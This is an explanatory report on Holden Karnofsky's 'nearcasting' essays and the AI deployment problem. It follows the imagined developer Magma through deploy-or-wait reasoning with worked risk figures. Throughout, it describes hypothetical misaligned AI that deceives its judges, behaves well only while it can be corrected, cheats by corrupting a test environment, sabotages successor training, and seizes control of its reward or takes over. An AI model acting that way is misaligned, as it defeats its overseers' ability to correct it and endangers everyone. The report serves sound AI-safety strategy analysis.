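# Nearcasting the AI deployment problem: what a leading developer should do with a modest lead

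## What is the deployment problem?

The AI deployment problem is the question of how and when to build and deploy powerful AI systems when their developer cannot be sure how safe they are or how close other developers are to deploying their own. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who funded work on AI risk, developed the idea in a series of essays in 2022 and 2023. He compared the developer's position to racing through a minefield. A company that moves too fast might cause a global catastrophe with its own system, but one that holds back might let a less careful developer deploy first.

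Most of the series follows an imagined company, Magma, which has good reason to think it could build such a system within a year and is somewhat ahead of its rivals. Karnofsky asks what Magma should do.

### The systems in question

Transformative AI means AI able to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The change Karnofsky has in mind would come mainly through science, from a kind of system he calls PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, Karnofsky (2023) describes PASTA as AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. That work includes AI research. Copies of the system could design better chips and training methods, the company could then run more copies and more capable ones, and those would do more research in turn. The essays treat the arrival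 of such a system as a turning point because of this loop. In *How to make the best of the most important century?*, Karnofsky (2021) put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The essays focus on this danger in capable systems and mostly set aside misuse, where a system faithfully carries out a malicious user's orders, although that is dangerous too.

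Such goals can arise because developers do not write a modern AI system's behaviour by hand. They train a neural network by a kind of trial and error, which produces a very large set of numbers called the model's weights. The code that runs the training may be fairly simple, but the weights are expensive to produce, and anyone who copies them has a working model at little further cost. Theft is therefore also part of the deployment problem, because Magma's caution does little to prevent harm if a reckless group has stolen the model.

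### Magma and the case for worry

Magma first appeared in July 2022 in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, an essay by Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Karnofsky's. Cotra imagined the company training a single model, "Alex", by a method she called human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT). Alex first learns to predict what comes next in text, video and other data, and then to imitate what a person would do at a computer. Magma then uses reinforcement learning to train Alex on maths puzzles, games, programming jobs, factual questions and business advice. Each attempt earns a numerical reward, and the training process adjusts the weights so that Alex earns more. Human judges set many of the rewards, though they sometimes defer to an automatic measure such as the score in a game. Developers were already using all of these techniques in 2022. Cotra supposed that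 the same techniques, with a larger model and a wider range of harder tasks, might be enough to produce transformative AI.

She then assumed that Magma races forward without stopping short of a model capable of defeating humanity, that HFDT keeps working at that scale, and that Magma's safety effort is naive, meaning that the company corrects the bad behaviour it can see in everyday use and takes only the most obvious precautions against an AI takeover. She concluded that a takeover is more likely than not under these assumptions.

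Cotra's argument starts from the fact that judges reward what looks good to them, and they make mistakes. When a judge believes something false, a model that knows the truth gets more reward by agreeing than by correcting the error. (In Cotra's example, a medieval church trains Alex, which would do better not to say that the Earth goes round the Sun.) A model able to do frontier science would also understand that it is in training, and would know its judges well enough to recognise these opportunities. Training therefore favours doing whatever wins approval, which Cotra calls "playing the training game", over honesty. When Magma punishes the deceptions it catches, the incentive shifts towards deceptions it is less likely to catch. While Alex stays in the laboratory, the harm is modest, mostly white lies and flattery. Once Magma deploys many copies, they do research faster than people can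 follow, and the judges can rely on little except crude signs such as profits. At that stage, the surest way to get a high reward may be to seize control of the reward itself. A model that cared about something else would have a similar reason to take over, because control would give it the freedom and resources to pursue that goal.

This establishes an incentive, but training might not produce a model that acts on it. Cotra considered the most natural reply, which is that honesty might be simpler for a network to learn, so training would settle on it even if it earned somewhat less reward. She was not persuaded by the versions she had heard, because they require deep learning to be strong enough to produce a transformative model yet weak in exactly the way that suits us. That is a fair reason not to rely on the reply, but it doesn't refute it. She also said that the story was not her main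 expectation. She thought it more likely that progress would be slower, that different models would specialise in different work, and that no sharp line would divide training from deployment. She assumed racing and a naive safety effort only to show what would happen without special measures.

Karnofsky (2022), *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, keeps Cotra's company, Magma, but drops those two assumptions. Magma now takes misalignment seriously and can delay somewhat before a rival catches up. Unlike in Cotra's version, it recognizes the danger in advance and has to decide what to do.

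### Why alignment does not settle the matter

The alignment problem is the technical problem of designing a powerful AI system that behaves as its designers intend. The deployment problem is strategic and political, and solving the alignment problem would not solve it. Karnofsky at one point supposes that a developer could make its system safe with about 10% more effort than a dangerous one would take. Magma would presumably make that effort. But many other companies and governments might also be building systems, and just one that skipped the extra 10% would put everyone at risk.

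Magma's decision also depends on whether its system is safe, and Cotra's argument suggests that ordinary testing may not reveal this. Karnofsky calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who appeared clean for years because he was good at hiding his doping. A model that has stopped misbehaving and a model that has learned not to get caught can produce identical test results. Magma must therefore decide while uncertain about both its own system and everyone else's.

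### Caution and competition

Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and during most of the series he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk that has since become Coefficient Giving. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, he discussed whether he regretted Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. The question was reasonable, because whether funding an AI company makes the world safer depends on what one thinks the main danger is. His 2021 essay had described two views of the danger that lead to nearly opposite advice.

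In the "caution" frame, the worst outcomes come from building transformative AI too fast or too carelessly. Karnofsky ranked misaligned AI as the worst of the possible transitions. A world in which countries or coalitions with very advanced technology compete to outpace one another, perhaps violently, is slightly better. Negotiated rules would be better still, and enough coordination to delay irreversible steps while people work out what future they want would be best. People who hold this view will want to build trust between the major powers, discourage investors and governments from spending heavily on AI research, and have laboratories think hard before they publish results or scale them up.

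In the "competition" frame, the main concern is who develops powerful AI first. If an authoritarian government or a reckless company leads, it will make the crucial decisions about a surge of new technology. The natural response is to promote AI development in less authoritarian countries and to speed up the laboratories whose leaders seem most likely to choose wisely. To people who favor caution, this looks likely to intensify a race.

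Karnofsky worried that people would favor the competition frame by default, and for poor reasons. People like the idea of helping the good side beat the bad side, and they are overconfident about which side is which. Speeding up AI is also lucrative and exciting, while misaligned AI sounds like science fiction. He still gave both frames serious weight and said he did not know which was more useful.

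Much of the disagreement stems from different views of how hard alignment is. If it is very hard, a developer that wins by rushing is likely to deploy something it cannot control, so it hardly matters which country or company wins. Who wins matters enormously if alignment is easy, because whoever builds transformative AI first can probably use it as they please. Specialists disagree about the risk. Karnofsky cited an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, in which some respondents put the chance that alignment failures would drastically worsen the future below 5%, others put it above 95%, and the rest fell in between.

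The frames can also combine. Karnofsky noted that a cautious person might favour moving fast now, so that one country gains a big enough lead to slow down later and work on safety. Magma is in roughly that position on the scale of a company. It already has a lead and has to decide how to use it.

### The essays and their author

For a funder, the two frames left an awkward situation. Many actions that would help under one theory of how things will go would do harm under another, as Karnofsky, in *AI Strategy Nearcasting*, put the difficulty. His way round it was to stop arguing about an indefinite future and work through one fairly concrete case, in which transformative AI arrives in a world much like today's. He called this nearcasting. The main texts came out over about seven months:

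- **25 August 2022.** *AI strategy nearcasting* explains the method and sets up the Magma scenario.
- **29 August 2022.** *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?* covers the technical measures Magma could take to keep its own systems safe.
- **September 2022.** A long analysis of the deployment problem itself divides Magma's task into phases. It also adds a second imagined organisation, IAIA, which monitors AI projects and acts against dangerous ones.
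- **22 December 2022.** *Racing through a minefield* condenses that analysis for general readers of Cold Takes, Karnofsky's blog.
- **13 January 2023.** *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* tells the story of a world that makes little preparation and ends up under the control of misaligned AI.
- **March 2023.** *Success without dignity* argues that things might still turn out well if the people in charge handle them badly.

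In the same month as that last essay, Karnofsky began a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy to explore working directly on AI safety, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He later became a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, where he wrote about voluntary safety commitments by AI companies. In 2025 he joined Anthropic, a leading AI developer. According to the Berkman Klein Center's profile, *Holden Karnofsky*, he works there on the design of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing the risks of more advanced models.

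Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, which gives him a large financial stake in its success. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025) remarks that this made it impossible for people to see him as independent wherever he worked. The connection is relevant because the essays leave room for the conclusion that a careful company in the lead should keep going, but it does not refute anything in them.

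In that 2025 interview, Karnofsky defended something close to this conclusion for Anthropic. He rejected the common view that AI companies are racing reluctantly and would all slow down if they could coordinate. He said too many of them don't believe in the risks or don't mind them, and would welcome Anthropic's withdrawal. He would still prefer slower progress, other things being equal. The following year, Anthropic revised its policy and dropped, among other commitments, one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic reasoned that following such a rule blindly while competitors pressed on would not make the world safer. Karnofsky had advocated the changes, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

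## What does nearcasting assume, and what can it show?

Karnofsky modelled the word "nearcasting" on "nowcasting". The polling site FiveThirtyEight ran a "Now-Cast" that estimated who would win an election held that day. This is easier than predicting the real result because nobody has to guess what will happen before the vote. A nearcast is simplified in a similar way. Its author assumes that the world is much as it is today and, usually, that AI companies still use their current methods.

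Karnofsky had earlier suggested something similar in a list of research questions about AI. To investigate how hard alignment will be, he proposed writing down an "anytime alignment" strategy, meaning the literal steps a developer would take if it suddenly became clear that today's techniques could produce transformative AI within a few months. The plan would name a helpful task to train the system for, the small experiments to run first, and the behaviour to look for before training it more broadly. Whoever wrote the plan would then estimate the chance of catastrophe if a developer followed it, show it to people who disagreed, and find out why. This gives people something more specific to argue about than how hard alignment is, such as whether a particular experiment would catch a deceptive model.

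The list also included an early version of Magma's problem. A laboratory is at least 95% confident that three more months of scaling would give it a virtual scientist, thinks it needs at least another year to align such a system, and has little idea how close anyone else is. Karnofsky knew of no plausible proposal for what the laboratory should do. He had sketched the best moves in a number of cases like this and looked for what they had in common. He found that protecting a trained model from theft was both very difficult and very important in a broad range of them, which is useful to know even if none of the cases comes true as written.

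### What the exercise is for

Karnofsky claimed three benefits for nearcasting and called all of them speculative. One is that it gives people a starting point. If they know what would be best in a world like today's, they can adjust for how the future is likely to differ. Stein-Perlman (2023) turns this into a procedure in *Framing AI strategy*. He imagines a near future in which someone could build powerful AI, asks what companies and governments could usefully do, and then asks which facts make those actions possible. For instance, some actions would work only if all the major laboratories believed in the risk. Finally, he asks how the real world will probably differ from the imagined one and how that changes the list of actions.

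Nearcasting also directs attention to worlds in which transformative AI arrives early. Those worlds will resemble the present most closely and leave the least time to react. AI will also take most people by surprise in them, so the few who prepared are likely to have an unusually large influence. These are reasons to prepare for early arrival even if it is unlikely. Work on a scenario with a one-in-ten chance is worth as much as work on one with a one-in-two chance if it would do five times as much good should the scenario happen.

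Karnofsky also hoped that people would repeat the exercise as the world changed, and learn from how their conclusions changed. He considered this feedback loop better than most of what the field has, but still not good. It is weak because nothing tests the earlier answer. Comparing two nearcasts made four years apart shows that an analyst changed his mind, and perhaps why, but not which answer was right.

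His main reservation was that people are arguably bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and that most of the knowledge we trust comes from observation and experiment. He expected any nearcast to look partly silly in hindsight. He still thought people did too little of such reasoning, because the stakes are so high that even a small gain in clarity would be very valuable. He also thought the evidence against long-range thinking was weaker than critics suppose. Past futurists rarely attached probabilities to their predictions, as good forecasters now do, so we may not learn much from their failures.

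Better forecasting practice might help less than Karnofsky hoped. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, notes that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Karnofsky's second defence is that some features of the future are much easier to predict than others. We can expect the average global temperature to rise over several decades without knowing whether it will rain on a given day next month. He likewise trusts predictions about what a technology will be able to do at a given price more than predictions about which products people will adopt. By that standard, Magma's technical predicament is easier to predict than the reactions of rivals and governments, on which much of the deployment analysis depends.

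### How well the scenario fits 2026

The Magma analyses make seven assumptions: one company leads; it has good reason to think it could build transformative AI within a year; it trains its models on human feedback; it can see little of how they work; the rest of the world has changed little; the company has some room to delay; and the main actors mean well. Different parts of the advice depend on different assumptions, some of which fit the world of late 2026 much better than others.

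Karnofsky focused on a single leader purely for convenience and thought he would say largely the same things about a larger number of laboratories. That seems right for most of the technical advice, since any developer should test its models carefully. It is less convincing for advice that depends on the leader's restraint. A company far ahead of everyone can hold back a dangerous technology by itself, but one of four equally advanced companies needs an agreement with the other three.

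In March 2026 the leading companies were nearly level by at least one measure. Stanford University's AI institute reported scores from a leaderboard on which people vote for the answer they prefer (Stanford HAI, 2026). Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points, xAI's 1,495, Google's 1,494 and OpenAI's 1,481. Under the usual Elo formula, the 22-point gap between first and fourth means that voters would prefer the top model to the fourth only about 53% of the time. However, popularity with voters is a poor guide to research ability, and the scores could miss a lead in unreleased models.

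Much more depends on Magma knowing that it is near. This knowledge justifies unusual measures and lets the company save its delay for when it matters. The best evidence about a real company is the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on internal data and roughly 15 interviews, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next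 year.

A doubling of pace is not enough to date the arrival of transformative AI. METR reported that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were both very uncertain about how to interpret the evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders know even less. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk, and it overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI automated it fully. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) then found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from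 them was low. A company that may have crossed its own threshold without noticing is in a worse position than Magma, whose year of clear warning may be the most generous assumption in the scenario.

Cotra's argument that models will learn to please their judges assumes that they are trained on human feedback, and many of the countermeasures follow from that assumption. Since 2022 developers have relied more on rewards that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. This makes flattery less useful to a model, but a model can still gain by cheating. Karnofsky describes a model that writes apparently working code while corrupting the development environment, so that the code seems to perform better than it does. If the trick raises the model's score, training will reinforce the habit of looking for similar tricks.

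The scenario assumes that Magma cannot see much of what goes on inside its models, so it must put a lot of effort into behavioural tests, deliberately limited systems and AI systems that check one another. If its researchers could read a model's motives from its internal state, they could reward honesty directly, and the Lance Armstrong problem would mostly go away. The assumption still holds today. Researchers can identify some of the concepts a model represents, but no developer can establish a large model's goals by examining its weights.

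In the scenario, the rest of the world has changed little apart from many new commercial uses of AI. Economic growth is below 30% a year (very roughly ten times today's rate), and no AI system can yet give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. Magma therefore deals with familiar governments and companies, and nobody else has powerful AI to defend themselves with. So far, the world in 2026 mostly fits this description. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of the frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026, but the world economy is nowhere near 30% growth. The exception is AI research, where METR's findings suggest that the loop in which AI speeds up AI research has already started in a weaker form. Karnofsky mostly placed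 this loop after Magma's breakthrough.

Magma could do very little without some room to delay, because a competitor would release a system like any it held back. Karnofsky assumed it could wait 6 to 24 months, either because it was well ahead or because its closest rivals were about as careful. Two researchers who extended his alignment analysis suspected this range might be unlikely, because laboratories either can cooperate and have more than two years, or compete and spy on one another and have less than six months. The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best models with downloadable weights had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. That is less than Magma's assumed minimum, though a gap in general capability scores is only a rough guide to how long anyone would need to match a transformative system.

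Finally, Karnofsky assumed that Magma and IAIA, the imagined monitoring body, are both good actors and recognise each other as such. He admitted that this was rosy, but chose it because it let him consider more strategies. If the assumption is wrong, Magma may be wary of telling IAIA anything, and IAIA may treat Magma as an opponent. It is hard to say whether the assumption holds in 2026, because caution and self-interest can look the same from outside. For example, Anthropic said that its redactions removed information that could accelerate other developers. A company would say that whether it was carefully following Karnofsky's advice on selective sharing or protecting its lead.

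### A very fast takeoff

If the world still looks much like ours and transformative AI is less than a year away, as the scenario stipulates, then the world is about to change extremely quickly. Karnofsky named this as a key way in which reality was likely to differ from his scenario. He expected the real transition to be much faster than most people imagine, but not quite as fast as the scenario implies.

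His earlier list of questions describes a range of takeoff speeds. In an extremely fast takeoff, a self-improving AI goes from not very capable to essentially able to take over the world within weeks. In a fast one, it takes around 5 to 10 years to get from a world like today's to one whose economy at least doubles every year. In a slow one, clear and widely accepted signs of the change appear well over a decade before any point of no return. Magma's situation falls between the extremely fast and fast cases.

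He kept the assumption partly because a short, crucial period is easier to picture when everything around it is familiar. He also thought that worlds in which transformative AI comes early probably have faster takeoffs, and he most wanted to prepare for those worlds. He thought it made sense to study one company deciding whether to deploy one very powerful system, and to generalise afterwards. The alternative was to study a company deciding for the twentieth time in a year whether to release something slightly more capable, and slightly more dangerous, than what was already out there.

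A company that makes many small decisions can learn from each release before the next, whereas Magma mostly can't. But no single release looks important enough to justify extraordinary measures, and the risks accumulate. If each of twenty releases independently carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, the total would be about 18%. Delay also becomes harder to use well. A company that spread a six-month lead evenly over twenty releases would have about nine days for each, and none left if the really dangerous system were the twenty-first.

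Developers in 2026 are closer to the second situation than to Magma's. Epoch AI measured an average gap of about four months of progress between closed and downloadable models, which is similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Advice about testing and security carries over easily to a world of small steps, but advice that depends on recognising the decisive moment doesn't, because there may be no such moment, or people may identify it only afterwards.

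### Ranking research with a nearcast

In a 2023 talk, Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher at Redwood Research, used nearcasting to decide which technical research to do. He asked what Magma would do if it had to align a transformative system now, and judged each kind of research by what it would add to that plan. He considered only a period of one or two years that begins with AI not yet very important and ends with the world economy doubling every month or so.

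His plan was deliberately ordinary. Magma would train a model on a great deal of text and then on the tasks it cared about, and would use other AI systems to help people judge the results. It would also stage situations in which the model appeared to have a chance to seize power, and see what it did. Shlegeris then sorted research by the reason for expecting it to improve on this plan:

- **Ready to go.** Magma would use the technique tomorrow. OpenAI had trained models to point out flaws in other models' answers, for example.
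- **Worst-case techniques.** These would work whatever the facts about AI systems turned out to be. Most of the value here came from theorists at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit.
- **Gain of function.** Researchers deliberately produce models that misbehave in the ways people fear, so that they have real failures to study.
- **Low-hanging fruit.** The project is cheap and seems vaguely relevant.
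- **Big if true.** Success would be wonderful but is uncertain. Shlegeris put interpretability here, the study of what happens inside a model.

The nearcast changes how promising these approaches look. Interpretability is very attractive in principle, but Magma could not have relied on it right away, and Shlegeris knew of no case where such research had produced a ready-to-use technique. He was most excited about gain of function, because a cheap trick becomes far more valuable once researchers have a misbehaving model to try it on. He expected cheap tricks to look better as transformative AI drew closer, and time to run out for theory and long shots.

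The ranking is reliable only to the extent that the scenario's assumptions are. Shlegeris said he felt least comfortable assuming that the laboratory would handle alignment sensibly; if it won't, he might do more good by trying to change its behaviour. He guessed that his research in the previous year was maybe twice as good as it would have been if he had barely thought about the future of AI, but he could imagine deciding a year later that the planning had been a waste of time.

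### Objections to the method

An early reader of Karnofsky's essay objected that the name "nearcasting" suggested a record of success that the method doesn't have. Election forecasters and meteorologists have such a record and learn quickly from their mistakes, so extending their methods a little is a modest step. The reader proposed "scenario planning absent radical transformations analysis", or SPARTA, instead. The complaint is fair, since a nearcast starts from stipulations rather than data such as polls. But Karnofsky was open about this difference, and the name doesn't affect the quality of his arguments. Another reader more usefully asked that nearcasters state their assumptions, keep track of arguments and rebuttals, and gather views systematically, because nobody can check this kind of work by experiment. The Magma essays state their assumptions clearly but do much less of the rest.

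A more serious worry is that people take vivid stories too seriously. If each of the seven stipulations had a 70% chance of holding, and they were independent, all seven would hold only about 8% of the time. A reader who has spent an hour with Magma may still come away thinking of it as the expected future. The two researchers who extended the alignment analysis warned about this, and said they would regret it if anyone mistook their suggestions for a promising plan. (They gave Magma a 25% and a 56% chance of avoiding catastrophe, so agreeing on a story settles less than one might hope.)

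People who write nearcasts can also lose sight of how bad the assumed situation is. Shlegeris later wrote that his talk had been far too relaxed about a plan that he thought carried something like a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover. He was used to arguing with people who put the risk higher, and he saw his job as helping developers make the best of whatever situation they were in. Both made it easy to forget that the situation was unacceptable.

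Karnofsky responds to this worry by looking for themes that hold across many scenarios and avoiding large bets on details. Protecting models from theft is one such theme, because it is important with either one leader or four, and whether takeoff lasts one year or ten. A plan that works only with a delay of exactly six months would be a large bet on a detail.

### Which questions can wait?

Some AI strategy researchers have argued that many questions about advanced AI should wait, because they expect AI tools and wider public attention to increase humanity's capacity for this kind of research enormously. For concreteness, they suppose that the early period ends a month or two after that capacity reaches 100 times today's level, perhaps in about five years, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 15. Today's work on a problem that arises later would then be a tiny share of the total. They would therefore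 postpone late questions, such as how to align a superintelligence or who should own distant galaxies, unless there is an active reason to start now. Stein-Perlman similarly favours early scenarios, on the grounds that someone who concentrates on AI arriving in 2030 is not neglecting AI arriving in 2040 but deferring some of that work to people who will know more.

This supports nearcasting in general but counts against the parts that look further ahead. Advice on what Magma should do this year is timely, but it may be too early to advise on how to run the world once misaligned AI is no longer a threat.

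One reply quantifies the argument. Suppose there is a 50% chance that more than 100 times as much work gets done on a question before anyone needs the answer, and a 50% chance that no appreciable extra work gets done. Today's work keeps less than 1% of its value in the first case and all of it in the second, so its expected value falls by about half. If the chance of later help is 90%, the expected value falls about tenfold. Topics often differ in value by more than a factor of two, so a 50% chance of later help is a reason to shift some effort away from a topic but not to abandon it.

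The same reasoning applies to dividing effort among topics. If returns are logarithmic, the marginal value of work on a topic is *v*/*x*, where *v* is the topic's importance and *x* is the work already done. If later work will make today's redundant with probability *p*, the expected marginal value is (1 − *p*)*v*/*x*. A sensible division makes this equal across topics, so *x* should be proportional to (1 − *p*)*v*. A topic where today's work has a 50% chance of becoming redundant should get half as much work as an equally important topic with no such chance, and a topic with a 90% chance should get a tenth as much.

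The remaining disagreement is about *p*. The reply gives three reasons to doubt that it exceeds 90% for many questions: AI might become excellent at engineering well before it is good at strategy, people outside the leading company might lack access to the best systems, and some answers are needed early because persuading people takes time. The evidence from Anthropic is at least consistent with uneven progress, since Lorica notes that much of it comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to more complex work. The advocates of waiting think that confidence above 90% is reasonable for some questions. Rather than apply a general discount, they would also prefer to consider separately the worlds in which help doesn't arrive and ask how much anyone can do there.

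Karnofsky did not want to count on asking even a trustworthy AI what to do. He imagined that the first transformative AI was a software copy of a human mind, which would be aligned in the relevant sense and could copy itself until the copies were collectively superintelligent. He still didn't think people could simply leave it to decide how to govern a world of digital people. Magma could postpone the deployment decision by asking its own system for advice, but it would first have to know whether to trust the system, which is most of what it is trying to decide.

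## Should the leader deploy its system or hold it back?

Magma has to decide without certainty, so it needs a way to weigh the risk of deploying against the risk of holding back. Karnofsky compares the situation to a race through a minefield in which a single mine could kill all the racers, including the careful ones.

### The minefield

This situation follows from three premises. First, transformative AI could arrive soon, and whoever deploys it first stands to gain a great deal of money and power. Second, such systems could well be misaligned, and making them safe may take significant extra work. Third, developers may be unable to tell whether a particular system is dangerous. One reason is the Lance Armstrong problem. Another is what Karnofsky calls the King Lear problem. A developer sees how a system behaves while people can still correct it and has to guess how it would behave once they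 can't, just as Lear learned how his daughters would treat him only after he had given them his kingdom.

The uncertainty about whether the system is safe arguably matters most. If tests reliably exposed dangerous systems, even a selfish developer would have good reason not to deploy one, since its own staff and owners would be among the victims. A careful developer could also show the test results to its rivals and expect most of them to stop. When the evidence is ambiguous, a rival can see a working product in the same kind of system and carry on in good faith.

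In Karnofsky's picture, cautious companies and governments can move either too fast or too slowly. He hopes they will always have enough combined power to contain the incautious ones, either by stopping them from deploying misaligned systems or by stopping those systems from causing a catastrophe. If the cautious actors move too fast, they will cause a catastrophe themselves. If they move too slowly, or give up AI development altogether, the incautious will end up with the more powerful systems. There may be no safe speed between these limits. If Magma needs three years to make its system safe and a careless rival is one year behind, every speed is either too fast or too slow, and Magma would have to change the rival's speed as well as its own.

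The analogy is imperfect in several ways. A racer can only avoid mines, but a developer can change how dangerous its AI system is by how it trains, tests and guards it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), makes a similar point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* against people who imagine AI development as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Going slowly therefore achieves little by itself. A developer that spends a six-month delay making its chatbot more popular is hardly any safer.

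The AI race also differs from a race through a minefield in two ways. A racer who steps on a mine finds out at once, but a misaligned system might behave well for months, so its developer could make a fatal mistake without knowing it. And a race normally ends when somebody wins, but even if Magma succeeded safely, any other developer could still cause a catastrophe that destroys Magma too.

AI development is only partly like a minefield where the people behind can walk in the leader's footprints. Rivals can follow Magma's safety methods if Magma publishes them, and Karnofsky, at a reader's suggestion, came to describe alignment work as charting a safe path instead of removing the mines. But a rival that copies Magma's methods for making models more capable will move faster without necessarily becoming any safer.

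### Action risk and inaction risk

Karnofsky uses "action risk" for the chance that Magma's own system causes a catastrophe, and "inaction risk" for the chance that someone else's system causes one while Magma holds back. In theory, he says, a developer should deploy if inaction risk is greater than action risk.

Deploying the leader's system can raise the total risk of catastrophe even if that system is safer than a rival's, so comparing the two systems' safety isn't enough to decide. Suppose Magma's system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a rival's has a 20% chance of causing one if Magma holds back. If deploying Magma's system cuts the risk from the rival by only a tenth, to 18%, the total risk rises from 20% to about 22%, because Magma adds more risk than it removes.

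Let *a* be the chance that Magma's system causes a catastrophe, *r* the chance that a rival's does if Magma holds back, and *f* the share of *r* that deploying would remove. The risk of catastrophe is *r* if Magma holds back and *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *f*)*r* if it deploys. If these probabilities are small, deploying is better roughly when *a* < *fr*, that is, when Magma's system removes more danger than it adds.

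The share *f* could even be negative. An impressive launch shows competitors what is possible and attracts money to the field, so it may bring forward the rival system that Magma is worried about. Amodei thinks a safety-minded company has more influence over the others when it leads, but that leading also accelerates the field. If the acceleration outweighs the influence, deploying makes things worse however safe Magma's own system is.

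"Deploying" also covers several decisions. A company can train a model, use it internally and offer it to the public, and it can stop after any of these steps. In August 2026, Anthropic had no plan to release an internal model it called "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, its top model. It was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

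Withholding a model from customers prevents them from misusing it, but does much less to reduce the risk from misalignment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that the near-term risk of sabotage by misaligned AI mostly concerns systems that AI companies use extensively themselves. Such a system could tamper with the training of its successors, or with the evidence about whether they are safe. Magma's most dangerous step may therefore be using the system for its own research, possibly months before any launch.

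### A worked example

The numbers below illustrate how the decision depends on timing and on defence. They are invented for this report and are not Karnofsky's.

Suppose Magma has a system it could deploy today with a 10% chance of catastrophe, and every six months of safety work halves that chance. No rival can deploy for the first 12 months. After that, if nobody has deployed, a rival does so with 25% probability in each half-year, and its system has a 40% chance of being catastrophic. To begin with, assume also that the first safe system anyone deploys ends the danger from everybody else.

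| When Magma deploys | Risk from Magma's system at that point | Chance that a rival has already caused a catastrophe | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Month 6 | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Month 12 | 2.5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Month 18 | 1.25% | 10% | 10.9% |
| Month 24 | 0.6% | 17.5% | 17.9% |
| Never | none | 40% | 40% |

If Magma waits until month 18, it deploys only in the 75% of cases where no rival has deployed first, so the total risk is 10% + 0.75 × 1.25% ≈ 10.9%, slightly less than the sum of the two risks. If Magma never deploys, some rival eventually will, and the total risk is the risk from the rival's system.

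Magma should use its whole lead before deploying. Waiting has no downside for the first year and reduces the risk by three quarters. Waiting another six months would reduce Magma's own risk by only 1.25 percentage points, while exposing the world to a 10% chance of catastrophe from a rival.

This advice assumes that a safe system protects everyone. If deploying at month 12 instead removes only a share *f* of the danger from rivals over the next half-year, the risk by month 18 is 2.5% + 97.5% × 10% × (1 − *f*). With no protection, the total is about 12.3%. Deploying and waiting are equally risky when *f* is about 13%, and Magma would do better to wait if *f* is lower.

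The break-even figure of 13% is low only because Magma has already done most of its safety work by month 12 and has little to gain from more. If its system had started with a 40% risk, the risk would still be 10% at month 12, and deployment would have to remove about 58% of the rival danger to be worthwhile. The figure also rises if deployment prompts the rival to move faster. With the original numbers, if Magma's launch raises the chance of a rival deploying in the next half-year from 25% to 30%, defence must remove about 28% of the danger to break even.

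The case for deploying therefore depends on whether safe systems can hinder misaligned ones. A safe system that writes excellent software and earns billions, but doesn't help with defence, gives Magma no reason to hurry. Karnofsky hopes that safe systems could help by, for example, finding and fixing security holes before a misaligned system exploits them. Magma needs at least a rough idea of whether they could do enough before it can apply his rule.

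### Why the bar should be high

Magma would have to apply the rule using its own estimates of how safe its system is, how dangerous its rivals' systems are and how soon they will arrive, all of which are hard to estimate. Karnofsky warns that a developer can easily persuade itself that its system is safer than everyone else's and that it should go ahead. The developer would also stand to gain money and prestige from believing this.

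Errors of this kind can reverse the answer in the worked example. If Magma thinks its system carries a 2.5% risk at month 12 when the true figure is 10%, it will believe that deploying breaks even if defence removes 13% of the rival danger, when defence really needs to remove 58%. If Magma is right about its own system but the rival's has a 10% chance of being catastrophic instead of 40%, the break-even point is about 62%. If it makes both mistakes, it should wait even with a perfect defence, although its own figures would strongly favour deploying. Deploying carries a 10% risk, while waiting until month 18 carries about 6%.

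Having more developers raises the risk that one of them deploys a dangerous system by mistake. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous system is safe, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is about 41%. The first to deploy is also more likely than the others to have been too optimistic.

Karnofsky can imagine a situation so bad that Magma and IAIA should accept a real risk of deploying a catastrophically misaligned system, because others are about to deploy something even more dangerous. He calls this a true last resort and wants a high bar for it, since whoever decides will probably be biased towards acting first. He says developers and governments have other drastic measures to consider, including suppressing dangerous AI projects.

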